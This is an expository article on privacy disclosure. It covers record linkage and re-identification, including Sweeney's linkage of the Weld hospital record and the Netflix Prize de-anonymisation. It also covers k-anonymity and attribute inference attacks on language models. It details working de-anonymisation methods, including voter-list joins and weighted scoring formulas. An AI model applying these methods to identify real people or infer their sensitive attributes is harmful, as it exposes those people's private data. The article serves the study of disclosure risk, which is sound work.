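# Auxiliary knowledge in record linkage and in attribute inference from language models

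## Released data, auxiliary information and the kinds of disclosure

Record linkage means deciding that two records from different sources describe the same person. Hospitals and statistical offices link records, for example, to merge two registers without counting anybody twice. An attacker can use the same method for re-identification, attaching a real identity to a record after the publisher has removed the name. Latanya Sweeney did this with the hospital record of a governor of Massachusetts, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did it with film ratings that Netflix had released. In both cases the attacker knew a few facts about someone and looked for the released record that matched them.

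Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have raised a similar worry because people ask them about named individuals, paste other people's writing into them and use them to search the web. An attacker who knows a woman's birth date and postcode can compare them with the rows of a hospital file. A language model produces text instead of a file of records, so it is less clear what the attacker could compare those facts with. The terms for analysing this problem come from statistical offices, which have to publish detailed data about people without exposing any of them.

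### The parts of a linkage attack

Suppose that a clinic publishes the following file, which covers all six of its patients.

| Row | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1958 | woman | 4021 | asthma |
| 2 | 1958 | woman | 4021 | diabetes |
| 3 | 1958 | man | 4021 | diabetes |
| 4 | 1971 | woman | 4021 | epilepsy |
| 5 | 1971 | man | 4035 | diabetes |
| 6 | 1971 | man | 4035 | diabetes |

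Each row is a record, and statisticians call a file of such rows microdata. Before release, the clinic removed the direct identifiers, which point to one person by themselves, such as a name, an address or a patient number. Sweeney argued in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that this step does not make data anonymous, because the remaining attributes often combine to single people out. Birth year, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers, which name nobody individually but together may fit only one person. The diagnosis is the sensitive attribute, which a patient would not want a stranger to learn. The distinction between quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes is loose, and Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues point out in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025) that income may count as sensitive in one country and as a quasi-identifier in another.

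A neighbour of a patient called Ruth knows that she was born in 1971 and lives in postcode 4021, and once saw her in the clinic's waiting room. This is all auxiliary information, meaning whatever the attacker knows about the target from outside the released data. The sighting matters as much as the birth year, because the neighbour learns from it that Ruth is in the file. The candidate pool, which is the set of records the neighbour searches for Ruth, initially contains six records, and only row 4 fits what the neighbour knows.

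Joan, born in 1958 in the same postcode, is safer because two rows fit her. Duncan and Lambert calculate the odds in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*. If the publisher holds *N* records and the attacker knows nothing that distinguishes the target from anyone else, each released record has a 1/*N* chance of being hers. If the attacker knows her quasi-identifiers exactly, and *N*(*x*) people in the publisher's file share her values *x*, each matching record has a 1/*N*(*x*) chance of being hers. That chance is one half for Joan and 1 for Ruth. Publishing only a random sample of the rows does not change 1/*N*(*x*). Sampling may leave Ruth's row out, but any released row that fits her is hers.

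But if the neighbour never saw Ruth at the clinic, the row might belong to another woman of her age, so the count has to include everybody in the district. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, describes how statisticians handle this case. They look for records that are unique in the released sample and ask how many people in the population, *F*, share the same combination of quasi-identifiers. A match is then right with probability 1/*F*. If four women born in 1971 live in postcode 4021, the neighbour has a one in four chance of being right. The sum of 1/*F* over all the unique records is the expected number of correct matches in the whole file. The publisher seldom knows *F*, so it has to estimate it from a statistical model of the population.

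Other people's records can help an attacker identify the target's. Duncan and Lambert imagine a file on two people with a single figure for each, altered slightly before release, and an attacker who expects the target's figure to be much lower than the other person's. If the publisher releases both records, the attacker can assign the lower one to the target with a probability of 0.89. If it releases only the lower record, the probability is 0.13, because that figure alone fits the other person better than the target. The higher figure fits the target even worse, so an attacker who sees both can infer that the lower one is probably the target's.

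Precision and recall measure how well an attack does across many targets. Suppose the attacker has the names, birth years, sexes and postcodes of all six patients. Linkage means sorting the 36 possible pairs of a name and a row into true links and false ones, and six of the pairs are true. Rows 3 and 4 each fit only one name, and the attacker gets both right. The attacker also guesses that row 1 is Joan's, but hers is row 2. Precision is the share of the attacker's identifications that are right, here two out of three. Recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies, here two out of six. Without the guess about Joan, precision would have been perfect and recall unchanged. In Duncan and Lambert's model, the attacker may decline to link, and does so when a wrong link would be worse, on average, than a missed one.

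### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

Identity disclosure occurs when the neighbour works out that row 4 is Ruth's, and attribute disclosure occurs when the neighbour then reads in that row that she has epilepsy. Duncan and Lambert separate both from inferential disclosure, in which the attacker uses the released data to learn something new about a person, perhaps only roughly, without tying any record to that person. For example, four of the clinic's six patients have diabetes, so someone who knows only that Paul goes there would guess, without finding his row, that he has diabetes. That guess would be right for two patients in three.

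Definitions of attribute disclosure differ. The two men born in 1971 in postcode 4035 both have diabetes, so anyone who knows that one of them is a patient learns his diagnosis for certain, though not which of the two rows is his. Hundepool and colleagues call this attribute disclosure, which their glossary defines as independent of identification. A National Academies panel gave a similarly broad definition in 1993, which the American Statistical Association reproduces. It requires only that the released file reveal sensitive information about someone. Duncan and Lambert use the term more narrowly, requiring a link to a particular record. Their definition is more useful for studying linkage because it separates what an attacker read in a person's record from what the attacker concluded from other people's records.

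The idea behind inferential disclosure goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius. Duncan and Lambert credit it to a 1974 paper, though the better-known statement dates from 1977. Dwork and Naor paraphrase it in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* as the requirement that a database reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. Dalenius also wrote the formal definition adopted in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), an early American guide for government agencies. The report's introduction acknowledges that almost any table about a population reduces uncertainty about people known to belong to that population.

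Dwork and Naor proved that auxiliary information prevents any useful database from meeting a natural formal version of Dalenius's standard. Suppose, for example, that a colleague knows Ruth earns exactly twice the average nurse's salary but does not know the average. A survey that publishes the average discloses Ruth's salary to that colleague, even if the survey was run carefully and she never took part in it.

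Statistical offices mostly do not try to prevent inferential disclosure. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a stranger who might estimate someone's income from the publicly known price of their house. They offer two reasons for not treating this as a breach. First, statistics exist so that people can learn how one thing relates to another, so an office that banned inference could publish nothing. Second, inferences describe groups, so they often predict individual members poorly. The first reason is a matter of principle, but the second is an empirical claim that holds only while the predictions stay poor.

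Identification and inference also put different people at risk. Several of the studies that Duncan and Lambert review treat unusual people as the most exposed, since outliers are easy to pick out of a file. Palley and Simonoff, whom they also cite, argue that typical people are the most exposed to inference, because a good statistical model predicts them best. Ruth, the clinic's only epileptic, is easy to find in the file, but her attributes are hard to infer. The reverse may well be true of Paul.

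Attackers can also mix the two approaches. Duncan and Lambert list three ways to learn an attribute: find the target's record and read it, find a similar person's record and copy the value, or draw a statistical conclusion from all the records. An attacker who mistakes row 1 for Joan's record, or row 5 for the record of the man in row 6, is accidentally copying a value from a similar person. In the men's case the copied value is still correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the attacker found the right record.

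### What a language model is, for this purpose

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Often they then train it further on a smaller and sometimes private collection, which is called fine-tuning. Given a prompt, the program picks a probable next word or word fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it adds is called the completion. The trained model consists of parameters and contains no table of people, but models still memorise some passages. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers recovered training text word for word, including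 phone numbers. It reports that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage recurs in the training data, and that longer prompts reveal more of the memorised text.

A completion can also draw on text that was not in the model's training data. A user can paste in a letter, a set of forum posts or a spreadsheet, and an operator can connect the model to a mailbox or a search engine so that other software adds messages or web pages to the prompt. This text affects the output without changing the model's parameters. An attacker might therefore join outside facts to a memorised passage, which is a trace of a real document, to a document included in the prompt, or to a statement generated from general patterns. The last of these is not based on any document about the person, but it can look just like the other two.

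### Two attacks called attribute inference

Attribute inference means deducing a person's unknown attribute from known ones, whether or not the attacker finds that person's record. In research on language models, the term refers to two different attacks.

Training-data attribute inference targets someone whose data was used to train the model. In the standard form, as Smith and colleagues describe it, the attacker has most of a training record but lacks one value, say Ruth's diagnosis. The attacker writes out a version of the record for each possible diagnosis, has the model score each version, and keeps the one with the highest probability. The attacker hopes this is the true version, because the model was trained on it. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, researchers used fill-in-the-blank sentences to try to recover patients' names together with their conditions from a model trained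 on hospital notes.

Text-based attribute inference targets whoever wrote the text in the prompt. The attacker collects a person's writing, such as a series of Reddit posts, gives it to the model and asks for the writer's likely age, occupation or home town. The attack does not require the writer's data to have been in the training data, because the posts contain the clues and training supplies general knowledge about what such clues tend to mean.

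The two attacks often appear under one heading. Smith and colleagues define attribute inference in terms of a "partially known training record" and, in the same section, report the attack on Reddit authors. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*, cover missing values in training records in one paragraph of their entry on the attack and attributes inferred from supplied text in the next. Huang, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models*, state that the attack aims to learn about the training data, but the version they run on large language models extracts gender, address and occupation from texts. A success rate quoted for "attribute inference" may therefore measure either how much a model retained about particular people or how well it infers attributes from text, and these call for different remedies.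 Retraining the model without Ruth's record would remove the information targeted by the first attack, but it would not protect her from the second if the attacker has her forum posts.

"Auxiliary" also has two meanings in this literature. In the clinic example it refers to facts about a target. Huang and colleagues use "auxiliary data" for the material an attacker has for building the attack, and distinguish four cases by whether the attacker has data that resembles the training set, part of the training set itself, data from another domain, or no data at all. This material can greatly affect an attack's accuracy. Smith and colleagues summarise an attack on a commercial-style text classifier in which the attackers first built a copy of the model by querying it, then trained a second program to predict attributes such as gender and age. The material they used did not have to include any information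 about the person whose attribute they wanted to infer. Their predictions were right more than 80 percent of the time when their queries resembled the original training data, and as little as 50 percent of the time when they did not.

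## Sweeney's linkage of records on shared demographics

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the Massachusetts governor's record in a file of medical data that contained no names. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, had given the file to researchers in the mid-1990s and also sold a copy to industry, believing the data to be anonymous. The file covered the medical care of about 135,000 employees and their relatives, with nearly a hundred attributes for each visit.

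### Joining the two files

The hospital file and the list of registered voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived, both gave each person's birth date, sex and ZIP code (the five-digit American postal code). The voter list also gave names and addresses. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) recalls buying the voter list on two diskettes for twenty dollars. A computer could join the files by finding the voters who matched each hospital row on all three values and writing their names beside it. The table below shows the result for five invented patients.

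| Row | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis | Voters with the same three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02138 | 4 March 1946 | male | influenza | Adam Reed |
| 2 | 02138 | 4 March 1946 | female | asthma | Carol Dunn |
| 3 | 02139 | 4 March 1946 | male | hypertension | none |
| 4 | 02139 | 12 June 1975 | female | fracture | Nina Shaw, Ellen Cole |
| 5 | 02141 | 2 May 1988 | male | diabetes | none |

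Rows 1 and 2 each match one name on the voter list. Row 4 matches two, and without further facts each is equally likely to be the right one. Rows 3 and 5 have no match because the man in row 3 never registered and the patient in row 5 is a child, who cannot be on a voter list.

An attacker who wants to identify one particular person can start from the voter list instead. Six people on the Cambridge list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. A hospital record with his birth date, sex and ZIP code therefore appeared to be his, and it listed diagnoses and prescriptions. Hayes (2014) reports in *American Scientist* that Weld confirmed the records were his.

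Most Cambridge voters were about as easy to single out as the governor. Sweeney (1997), in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, counted how many of the 54,805 people on the voter list had a unique combination of values. Birth date alone was unique for 12 percent of them, birth date and sex for 29 percent, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69 percent, and birth date and full postal code, which covers a much smaller area, for 97 percent.

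### How many people the three facts single out

A hypothetical ZIP code with 25,000 residents, all of whom live to 80, illustrates the arithmetic behind these percentages. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, or 0.43 residents per combination. If the residents are spread evenly at random among the combinations, the chance that none of the other 24,999 shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^24,999, or about 0.65, so roughly 65 percent of residents have a unique combination. If the file gives the year of birth instead of the full date, there are only 160 combinations, with about 156 residents in each, and practically nobody is unique.

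The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In a similar calculation, Hayes assumes 10,000 people per ZIP code and birth dates spread over a hundred years, and gets 87 percent. Real populations are also uneven. Weld's ZIP code is near Harvard and MIT and had about a thousand 20-year-old men, of whom only about 6 percent would have had a birth date that none of the others shared.

The best-known national estimate is also 87 percent, or 216 million of the 248 million Americans in the 1990 census. It comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, where Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the size of each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 birthdays × 2 sexes × 6 birth years = 4,380 combinations. Sweeney counted all of a ZIP code's residents in that band as probably unique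 if there were 4,380 or fewer, and none of them if there were more. This rule overestimates uniqueness in bands at or just under the limit. If 4,380 people were distributed at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent would have a combination to themselves.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's estimate with a finer method and got 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000. Golle started from the number of people, *n*, of one sex and one year of age in a ZIP code, and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. The expected number who share a birthday with no one else in the group is then *n*(364/365)^(*n*−1). About 76 of 100 such people would be unique, but only about 127 of 500. Golle lacked details of Sweeney's method and so could not explain the gap between the two estimates, but suspected that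 it came from the coarse age data that the 1990 census provided for ZIP codes. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably explains much of the gap. Sweeney later described the 87 percent as an upper limit, and a little over 60 percent is the better figure to quote.

The two studies agree that the exact day of birth matters most. When Golle replaced it with the month and year, the share of unique people fell from 63 to 4 percent, and with the year alone it fell to 0.2 percent. The share also rises quickly after age 50, and Golle concluded that the medical data of old people need much greater care.

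### The objection that the voter list was incomplete

The only person who matches a record on the voter list may not be the only match in the city. Suppose that a second man in ZIP code 02138, also born on 4 March 1946, never registered to vote. The join would still return only Adam Reed for row 1, although the row might be the other man's. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that this flaw undermines the most famous case in the field. The voter list covered just over half of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents and omitted about 35 percent of adults. To be certain of a match, an attacker would need what Barth-Jones calls a perfect population register, which hardly anyone has.

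Barth-Jones then estimates from census figures that between 150 and 175 men of about Weld's age lived in his ZIP code. The chance that none of them shared his exact birthday was between 62 and 66 percent, so the voter list alone left roughly a one in three chance that the match was wrong.

That calculation overstates the doubt because it includes the registered men, whom the list had already ruled out. If 35 percent of the 174 men were unregistered, about 61 could have shared Weld's birthday without appearing on the list, and the chance that none did is about 85 percent. Even if one did, the row would have been Weld's about half the time, assuming that both men were equally likely to be in the hospital file. On those assumptions, the match had about a 92 percent chance of being right. It was still not certain, and Barth-Jones's general point holds.

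Barth-Jones is also right that Weld was an unusually easy target. As governor, Weld was a state employee, so an attacker could expect to find him in the file. In May 1996 Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony in front of television cameras. Newspapers named the hospital and reported the tests, the discharge the next day and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had followed the news could have recognised the record from those details, and Barth-Jones considers the voter list unnecessary. An attacker looking for an ordinary resident would not have known whether that person had been in hospital.

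Hayes accepts that uniqueness is a matter of probability but argues that the attack can still do harm. Courts use fingerprints, even though a fingerprint also can't be compared with those of the whole population. The standard of proof should also depend on the purpose. A match on three demographic facts should not be enough to send anyone to prison. But a stranger who is 92 percent sure of a patient's diagnosis has learned a great deal, and if a researcher has promised patients confidentiality, "even a tentative identification represents a breach of trust".

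### Later re-identifications and how many were right

Critics had also complained that re-identification studies rarely checked whether their matches were correct. Sweeney and colleagues answered with data from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their own genetic and medical information. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of 1,130 volunteers had stated their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the team used voter rolls and other public records to identify 241 of those 579, or 42 percent. The project, which knew the volunteers' names, confirmed 97 percent of the matches when it allowed for nicknames and variant first names. Sweeney's laboratory puts the share of correct matches at 84 to 97 percent in AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*.

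Hayes reports the result for voter lists alone, which bears directly on Barth-Jones's objection. The lists produced 130 unique matches for the 579 profiles, and the project confirmed at least 121 of them. Precision was therefore at least 93 percent, although recall from these incomplete lists was only about 21 percent.

The Genome Project profiles contained full birth dates, which American hospitals may no longer publish so freely. Since 2003, a federal privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health information law, has offered hospitals and insurers a standard way to release data, known as Safe Harbor. It permits the year of birth but not the day, and usually only the first three digits of the ZIP code. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* therefore argued that the Genome Project result did not discredit de-identification done properly. Barth-Jones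 calculates that under these limits Weld would have shared his values with about 7,300 other people in his three-digit ZIP area, which covers much of Boston and had 1.25 million residents. He also cites a 2011 government test in which experts tried to link about 15,000 hospital records, stripped to the Safe Harbor standard, with a commercial database, and the hospitals confirmed two correct matches.

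Safe Harbor does not bind state governments when they release data that their own laws oblige hospitals to report. The State of Washington sold a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011 for fifty dollars. The file gave each patient's ZIP code, age in years and months, hospital and month of discharge, but no birth date. Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, searched local newspapers from 2011 for stories about people in hospital. Most concerned road accidents and assaults, and typically gave a name, an age, a home town and the date of the incident. Sweeney translated the injuries and accidents into hospital diagnosis codes, looked up further details in public records and searched the state file for each patient. Of 81 people whose stays should have been in the file, 35 (43 percent) matched exactly one record. A newspaper reporter verified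 matches by contacting the patients.

People whose accidents reach the newspapers are not typical patients, but an employer or a creditor often knows the same facts about someone that a news story would report, such as roughly when they went into hospital and why. In this attack the crash served as a quasi-identifier, much as Weld's public collapse could have.

### k-anonymity and the groups it fails to protect

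Sweeney proposed defending against linkage by making every link ambiguous. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* rows. The publisher usually achieves this by making values less precise, for instance by replacing birth dates with birth years and removing the last digit of the ZIP code. An attacker who knows the target's values exactly then finds at least *k* matching rows and has at most a 1/*k* chance of picking the right one.

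The definition restricts only the quasi-identifiers, not the diagnoses. In Sweeney's table illustrating *k* = 2, the two Black women born in 1965 in the same area both have hypertension, and the two white men born in 1967 both have chest pain. A neighbour who knows that one of these women is in the table learns that she has hypertension. The clinic's file revealed the two men's diabetes in the same way, even though their rows were 2-anonymous.

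Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity* and show that it need not be rare. Suppose a publisher divides 60,000 records into 12,000 groups of five, and each patient has one of three equally common conditions that are unrelated to age or address. The chance that all five members of a group have the same condition is 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81. About 148 groups will therefore be uniform, and the table will reveal the conditions of about 740 people even though it is 5-anonymous.

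Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain a good spread of sensitive values. In the simplest version, each group must have at least ℓ different values, so an attacker has to rule out ℓ − 1 of them to be certain of a person's value. General knowledge can sometimes rule values out. In one example, four records match a Japanese woman, two with heart disease and two with a viral infection. An attacker who knows that heart disease is very uncommon among Japanese people concludes that she almost certainly has the infection. The attacker has combined the released rows with a fact about a population, which is already close to inference without a record.

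A second release can also undo the protection. Sweeney gives an example of two 2-anonymous versions of one table, one with less precise places and the other with less precise ages. Both include the medical problem in full. An attacker can match rows on that column to combine the exact ZIP code from one version with the exact birth year from the other, and some people in the combined table are unique again. The attacker uses the medical problem as a quasi-identifier, though the publisher had treated it as the secret to protect.

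### What the attack takes for granted

Sweeney's method needs a fixed list of quasi-identifiers, and *k*-anonymity explicitly assumes that the publisher can tell which attributes also appear in outside sources. Sweeney concedes that a publisher may misjudge this, since it cannot know what every recipient knows, and looks to contracts and laws for protection in such cases. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney says that any unique combination found in both files can be used to link records, whether or not it is demographic. A publisher can try to list the dangerous combinations when a file has a few columns, such as birth date and sex, but not when it has thousands, as in a file of film ratings.

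The simple join also needs exact values. If the hospital had mistyped the birth date of the man in row 1 as 5 March, or if he had moved since he registered to vote, the join would have found no match or possibly matched him to someone else. Barth-Jones lists such discrepancies among the main obstacles for a real attacker, since people move house, organisations code the same fact differently, and clerks make mistakes. More tolerant matching methods can overcome some of these errors, but they make it less certain that a match is right.

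Finally, the attack requires a record of a real event. The Commission's file contained a row about Weld because a hospital had treated him and the treatment had to be paid for. A row might contain a wrong code, but every row came from a real patient's visit. Once Sweeney had established which row was Weld's, she could read his diagnosis from it.

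## The Netflix Prize attack and the assumptions it rests on

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers. It offered a million dollars to anyone who could use them to predict ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than its own software. Each entry contained a subscriber number, a film, a rating from one to five stars and the date of the rating. The release covered 17,770 films, of which the average subscriber had rated about 209.

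Netflix had left out names, addresses and other direct identifiers, and it told contestants that the data contained no customer information that should be kept private. It said that even contestants who knew all their own ratings and the dates of those ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because it had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of the entries. Two weeks later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, published a draft that argued the opposite. Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010) that Netflix had dismissed their claims as "absolutely without merit".

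Netflix seems to have altered the released ratings only slightly. For *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of these people in the release. One person's released record differed from the original in 1 of 306 ratings, and the other's in 5 of 229. The subscribers may have changed even those few ratings later.

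### Any known fact can help to identify someone

Sweeney's attack on the hospital file used the same three facts for every patient. Narayanan and Shmatikov let the attacker use any ratings the attacker happens to know, which can differ for each target. If a woman tells a colleague about four films she has seen and roughly when she saw them, those four films become her quasi-identifiers, but they may be useless for identifying the next person the colleague looks up. A publisher can't list the dangerous columns in advance, because they depend on what the attacker has learned about each target.

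Ratings also cannot be divided cleanly into identifying and sensitive attributes, because one subscriber may post a rating online under her real name while another would hide the same rating from his family.

The attacker's facts can be inexact or wrong. The colleague may misremember a date by two weeks, or think the woman saw a film she only talked about. Narayanan and Shmatikov treat these errors and the publisher's deliberate alterations as the same problem, since both make the attacker's version of a rating differ somewhat from the released one. A method that tolerates the attacker's errors therefore also tolerates noise in the released data.

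### Sparsity

The attack works because hardly any two subscribers have similar rating histories. Narayanan and Shmatikov measure the similarity of two records by counting the films on which the records agree and dividing by the number of films that appear in either record. Two ratings of the same film agree if both the stars and the dates fall within a chosen margin. If two subscribers have each rated 200 films, with 40 in common, and agree on all 40, their records contain 360 different films and the similarity is 40/360, or about 0.11.

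A dataset is sparse at a similarity level *s* if at most a small share *p* of its records have a neighbour with similarity above *s*. In the Netflix data, the vast majority of records had no neighbour above 0.5, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov ignored star ratings and dates and compared only the lists of films. Two subscribers with 200 films each would need at least 134 in common to exceed 0.5.

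Most of the variety comes from less popular films, which each have few raters but together account for most of the ratings. About 93 percent of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the 100 most-rated, and 80 percent had rated at least ten outside the top 500.

Sparsity also defeats *k*-anonymity, the protection Sweeney proposed. To make every film history match several others, Netflix would have had to delete or blur most of their contents, leaving the contestants little to work with.

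### Scoring the records

The attacker scores every record in the release by comparing it with the known facts. In the basic version, a film adds its weight to a record's score only if the record's rating and date for that film fall within the margin. The weight is 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. With base-10 logarithms, a film with 100 raters has a weight of 1/2 and a film with 100,000 raters has a weight of 1/5, so the obscure film counts 2.5 times as much. The ratio is the same in any base.

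Suppose the colleague remembers only three of the woman's films. These have 100, 10,000 and 100,000 raters, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The table shows the three records with the highest scores.

| Record | Film with 100 raters | Film with 10,000 raters | Film with 100,000 raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | match | match | match | 0.95 |
| B | no match | match | match | 0.45 |
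| C | match | no match | no match | 0.50 |

Record C matches only the rare film but scores higher than B, which matches both popular ones. Record A has the best score, but that alone proves little, because some record will have the best score even if Netflix never released the woman's record.

Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore add a test based on eccentricity, which is the gap between the best and second-best scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. In the Netflix experiments, the attacker accepts the best record only if the gap is more than 1.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.1, record A leads C by 4.5 standard deviations, so the colleague accepts A. If A were missing from the release, C would lead B by only half a standard deviation, and the colleague would conclude that the release did not include the woman's record.

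The attack fails if another person's record scores highest, or if the right record scores highest but its lead over the runner-up is below the attacker's threshold. A higher threshold makes the attacker accept fewer false matches and reject more true ones, so it raises precision and lowers recall.

The weighted rule, Scoreboard-RH, tolerates mistakes because it adds up the weights. If one film is wrong, the true record loses only the points for that film. Narayanan and Shmatikov also describe a simpler rule, Scoreboard, which scores a record by its worst match on any of the known facts, so a single mistaken film eliminates the true record.

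For the Netflix data they refined the rule further, so that a near miss earns part of the points. A rating that is *r* stars out earns e^(−*r*/1.5) of a point and a date that is *d* days out earns e^(−*d*/30), and the film's weight multiplies the sum. An error of one star therefore leaves 0.51 of a point, and an error of two weeks leaves 0.63. (The formula as printed lacks the minus signs and the absolute values. Taken literally, it would match a remembered five-star rating better with a one-star record than with a five-star one.)

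Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because they gave the best results on this dataset. They argue that this tuning is fair because a real attacker would do it too. An attacker could do so by drawing sample facts from the released records and checking which settings recover the right records.

### How many facts are enough

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved how many facts are sufficient in the worst case. Let *N* be the number of records, *ε* the risk of failure that the attacker will accept, and *δ* the share of the target's ratings on which a dissimilar record disagrees. The attacker needs at least

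*m* = (log *N* − log *ε*) / (−log(1 − *δ*))

randomly chosen facts about the target, all of them approximately correct. The attacker then ends up, with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, with a record whose similarity to the target's is above 1 − *ε* − *δ*. If the dataset is sparse at that level, the record is the target's own.

The proof starts from the chance that a dissimilar record agrees with one randomly chosen fact, which is less than half when *δ* = 0.5. The chance that it agrees with all *m* facts is then at most (1/2)^*m*, and the chance that at least one dissimilar record among the 480,189 in the dataset agrees with all *m* is at most 480,189 × (1/2)^*m*. This bound is 5.7 percent with 23 facts and 2.9 percent with 24, so an attacker who accepts a 5 percent risk needs 24. Doubling the number of subscribers would require only one more fact.

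An attacker who will accept a shortlist needs fewer facts. Under the same assumptions, 16 facts leave an average of at most about seven false matches alongside the true record.

The figure of 24 is high because the calculation allows for another record that matches almost half of the target's ratings. If no other record matched even a tenth of them, the same calculation would give seven.

The theorem applies to Scoreboard, not to the weighted algorithm that Narayanan and Shmatikov ran on the Netflix data. *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions* (Datta, Sharma and Sinha, 2012) points this out and then proves a result for a close variant of the weighted algorithm. If each of the attacker's facts is at most 10 percent off, the true record scores at least 90 percent of the maximum possible. A wrong record would then have to score above the maximum to lead the runner-up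 by more than 10 percent of the maximum, which is impossible, so a record with that large a lead must be the right one.

Datta and colleagues found that the conditions of their theorem held for 90 percent of the Netflix records when the errors stayed below 10 percent. But they assume throughout that the release contains the target's record, so their proof gives no guarantee to an attacker who doesn't know whether it does.

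Narayanan and Shmatikov also examined what happens when the attacker finds a similar person's record instead of the target's. When most of the films the attacker knew about were rare, a record that matched those facts well usually resembled the target's whole history too. They count this as a breach, since their definition requires only that the attacker find a record sufficiently like the target's. Duncan and Lambert would describe it as copying a value from a similar person. The distinction rarely matters in very sparse data, because there is seldom anyone similar enough to copy from.

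### What the experiments found

Narayanan and Shmatikov measured how few facts are enough to identify a record in practice by taking ratings from records in the release, adding errors to them, and checking whether the algorithm found the same records again.

| What the attacker knows | Share of records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be completely wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
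| 2 ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most-rated, of which 2 may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

These numbers are far below the worst case of 24. Even for the 32 percent of records that two ratings did not single out, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits, enough to pick one record from eight equally likely ones. An attacker with no facts would need about 19 bits. In some cases, also knowing how many films the target had rated, even with an error of 50 percent, more than doubled the chance of a complete identification.

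Dates matter a great deal, and without them two films were no longer enough to identify a subscriber. The original method has also been easiest to improve on when the attacker knows two ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that, with two ratings, a program built on the language model GPT-5 linked 79.2 percent of targets in pools of 1,000 subscribers, compared with 56.0 percent for the original algorithm.

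The experiments made the attacker's task easier because Narayanan and Shmatikov took the facts from the released records. Every target was therefore in the release, and every correct fact appeared in the target's record. The colleague at lunch can't assume either. Netflix had about four million subscribers at the end of 2005 and released the records of roughly one in eight, so a search for most subscribers should have found no match.

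To check this further, they ran the algorithm with facts about a randomly chosen record, then deleted that record from the dataset and ran the algorithm again. The algorithm was correct with high probability both times, finding the record in the first run and reporting no match in the second.

A version of Barth-Jones's objection about men missing from the voter list also applies here. A released record might fit the attacker's facts only because it resembles the record of a subscriber whom Netflix left out. Narayanan and Shmatikov reply that if the sample is sparse, the full database must be sparse too, because otherwise the sample would contain some pairs of similar records.

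That reply is sound but leaves some room for error. If a subscriber has only one near-twin, that near-twin has a one in eight chance of being in a random sample of this size. So if 1 percent of the released records had a near-twin in the release, up to about 8 percent of all subscribers could have one in the full database. Narayanan and Shmatikov expect the real difference to be much smaller. Netflix's sample was also not uniformly random, and they suspect it consisted of people who had rated more than 20 films. But choosing active subscribers would not hide similar pairs. To hide them, Netflix would have had to remove one member of each pair, which would have spoiled the data for the contest.

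### The test with public film reviews

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the attack with facts from an independent source, the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. They used only a small sample because the site's terms restricted automated collection. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008), an earlier version of the study, gives the sample size as a few dozen users, and the published version gives it as around 50.

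The public ratings were messier than the simulated ones. Many of the films on IMDb were not in the Netflix data, some users had written comments without giving stars, and people did not necessarily rate a film on both sites at the same time. The algorithm still found two strong matches, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. One was based mainly on the ratings and the other mainly on the dates. For nearly all the other users, the eccentricity was no more than 2.

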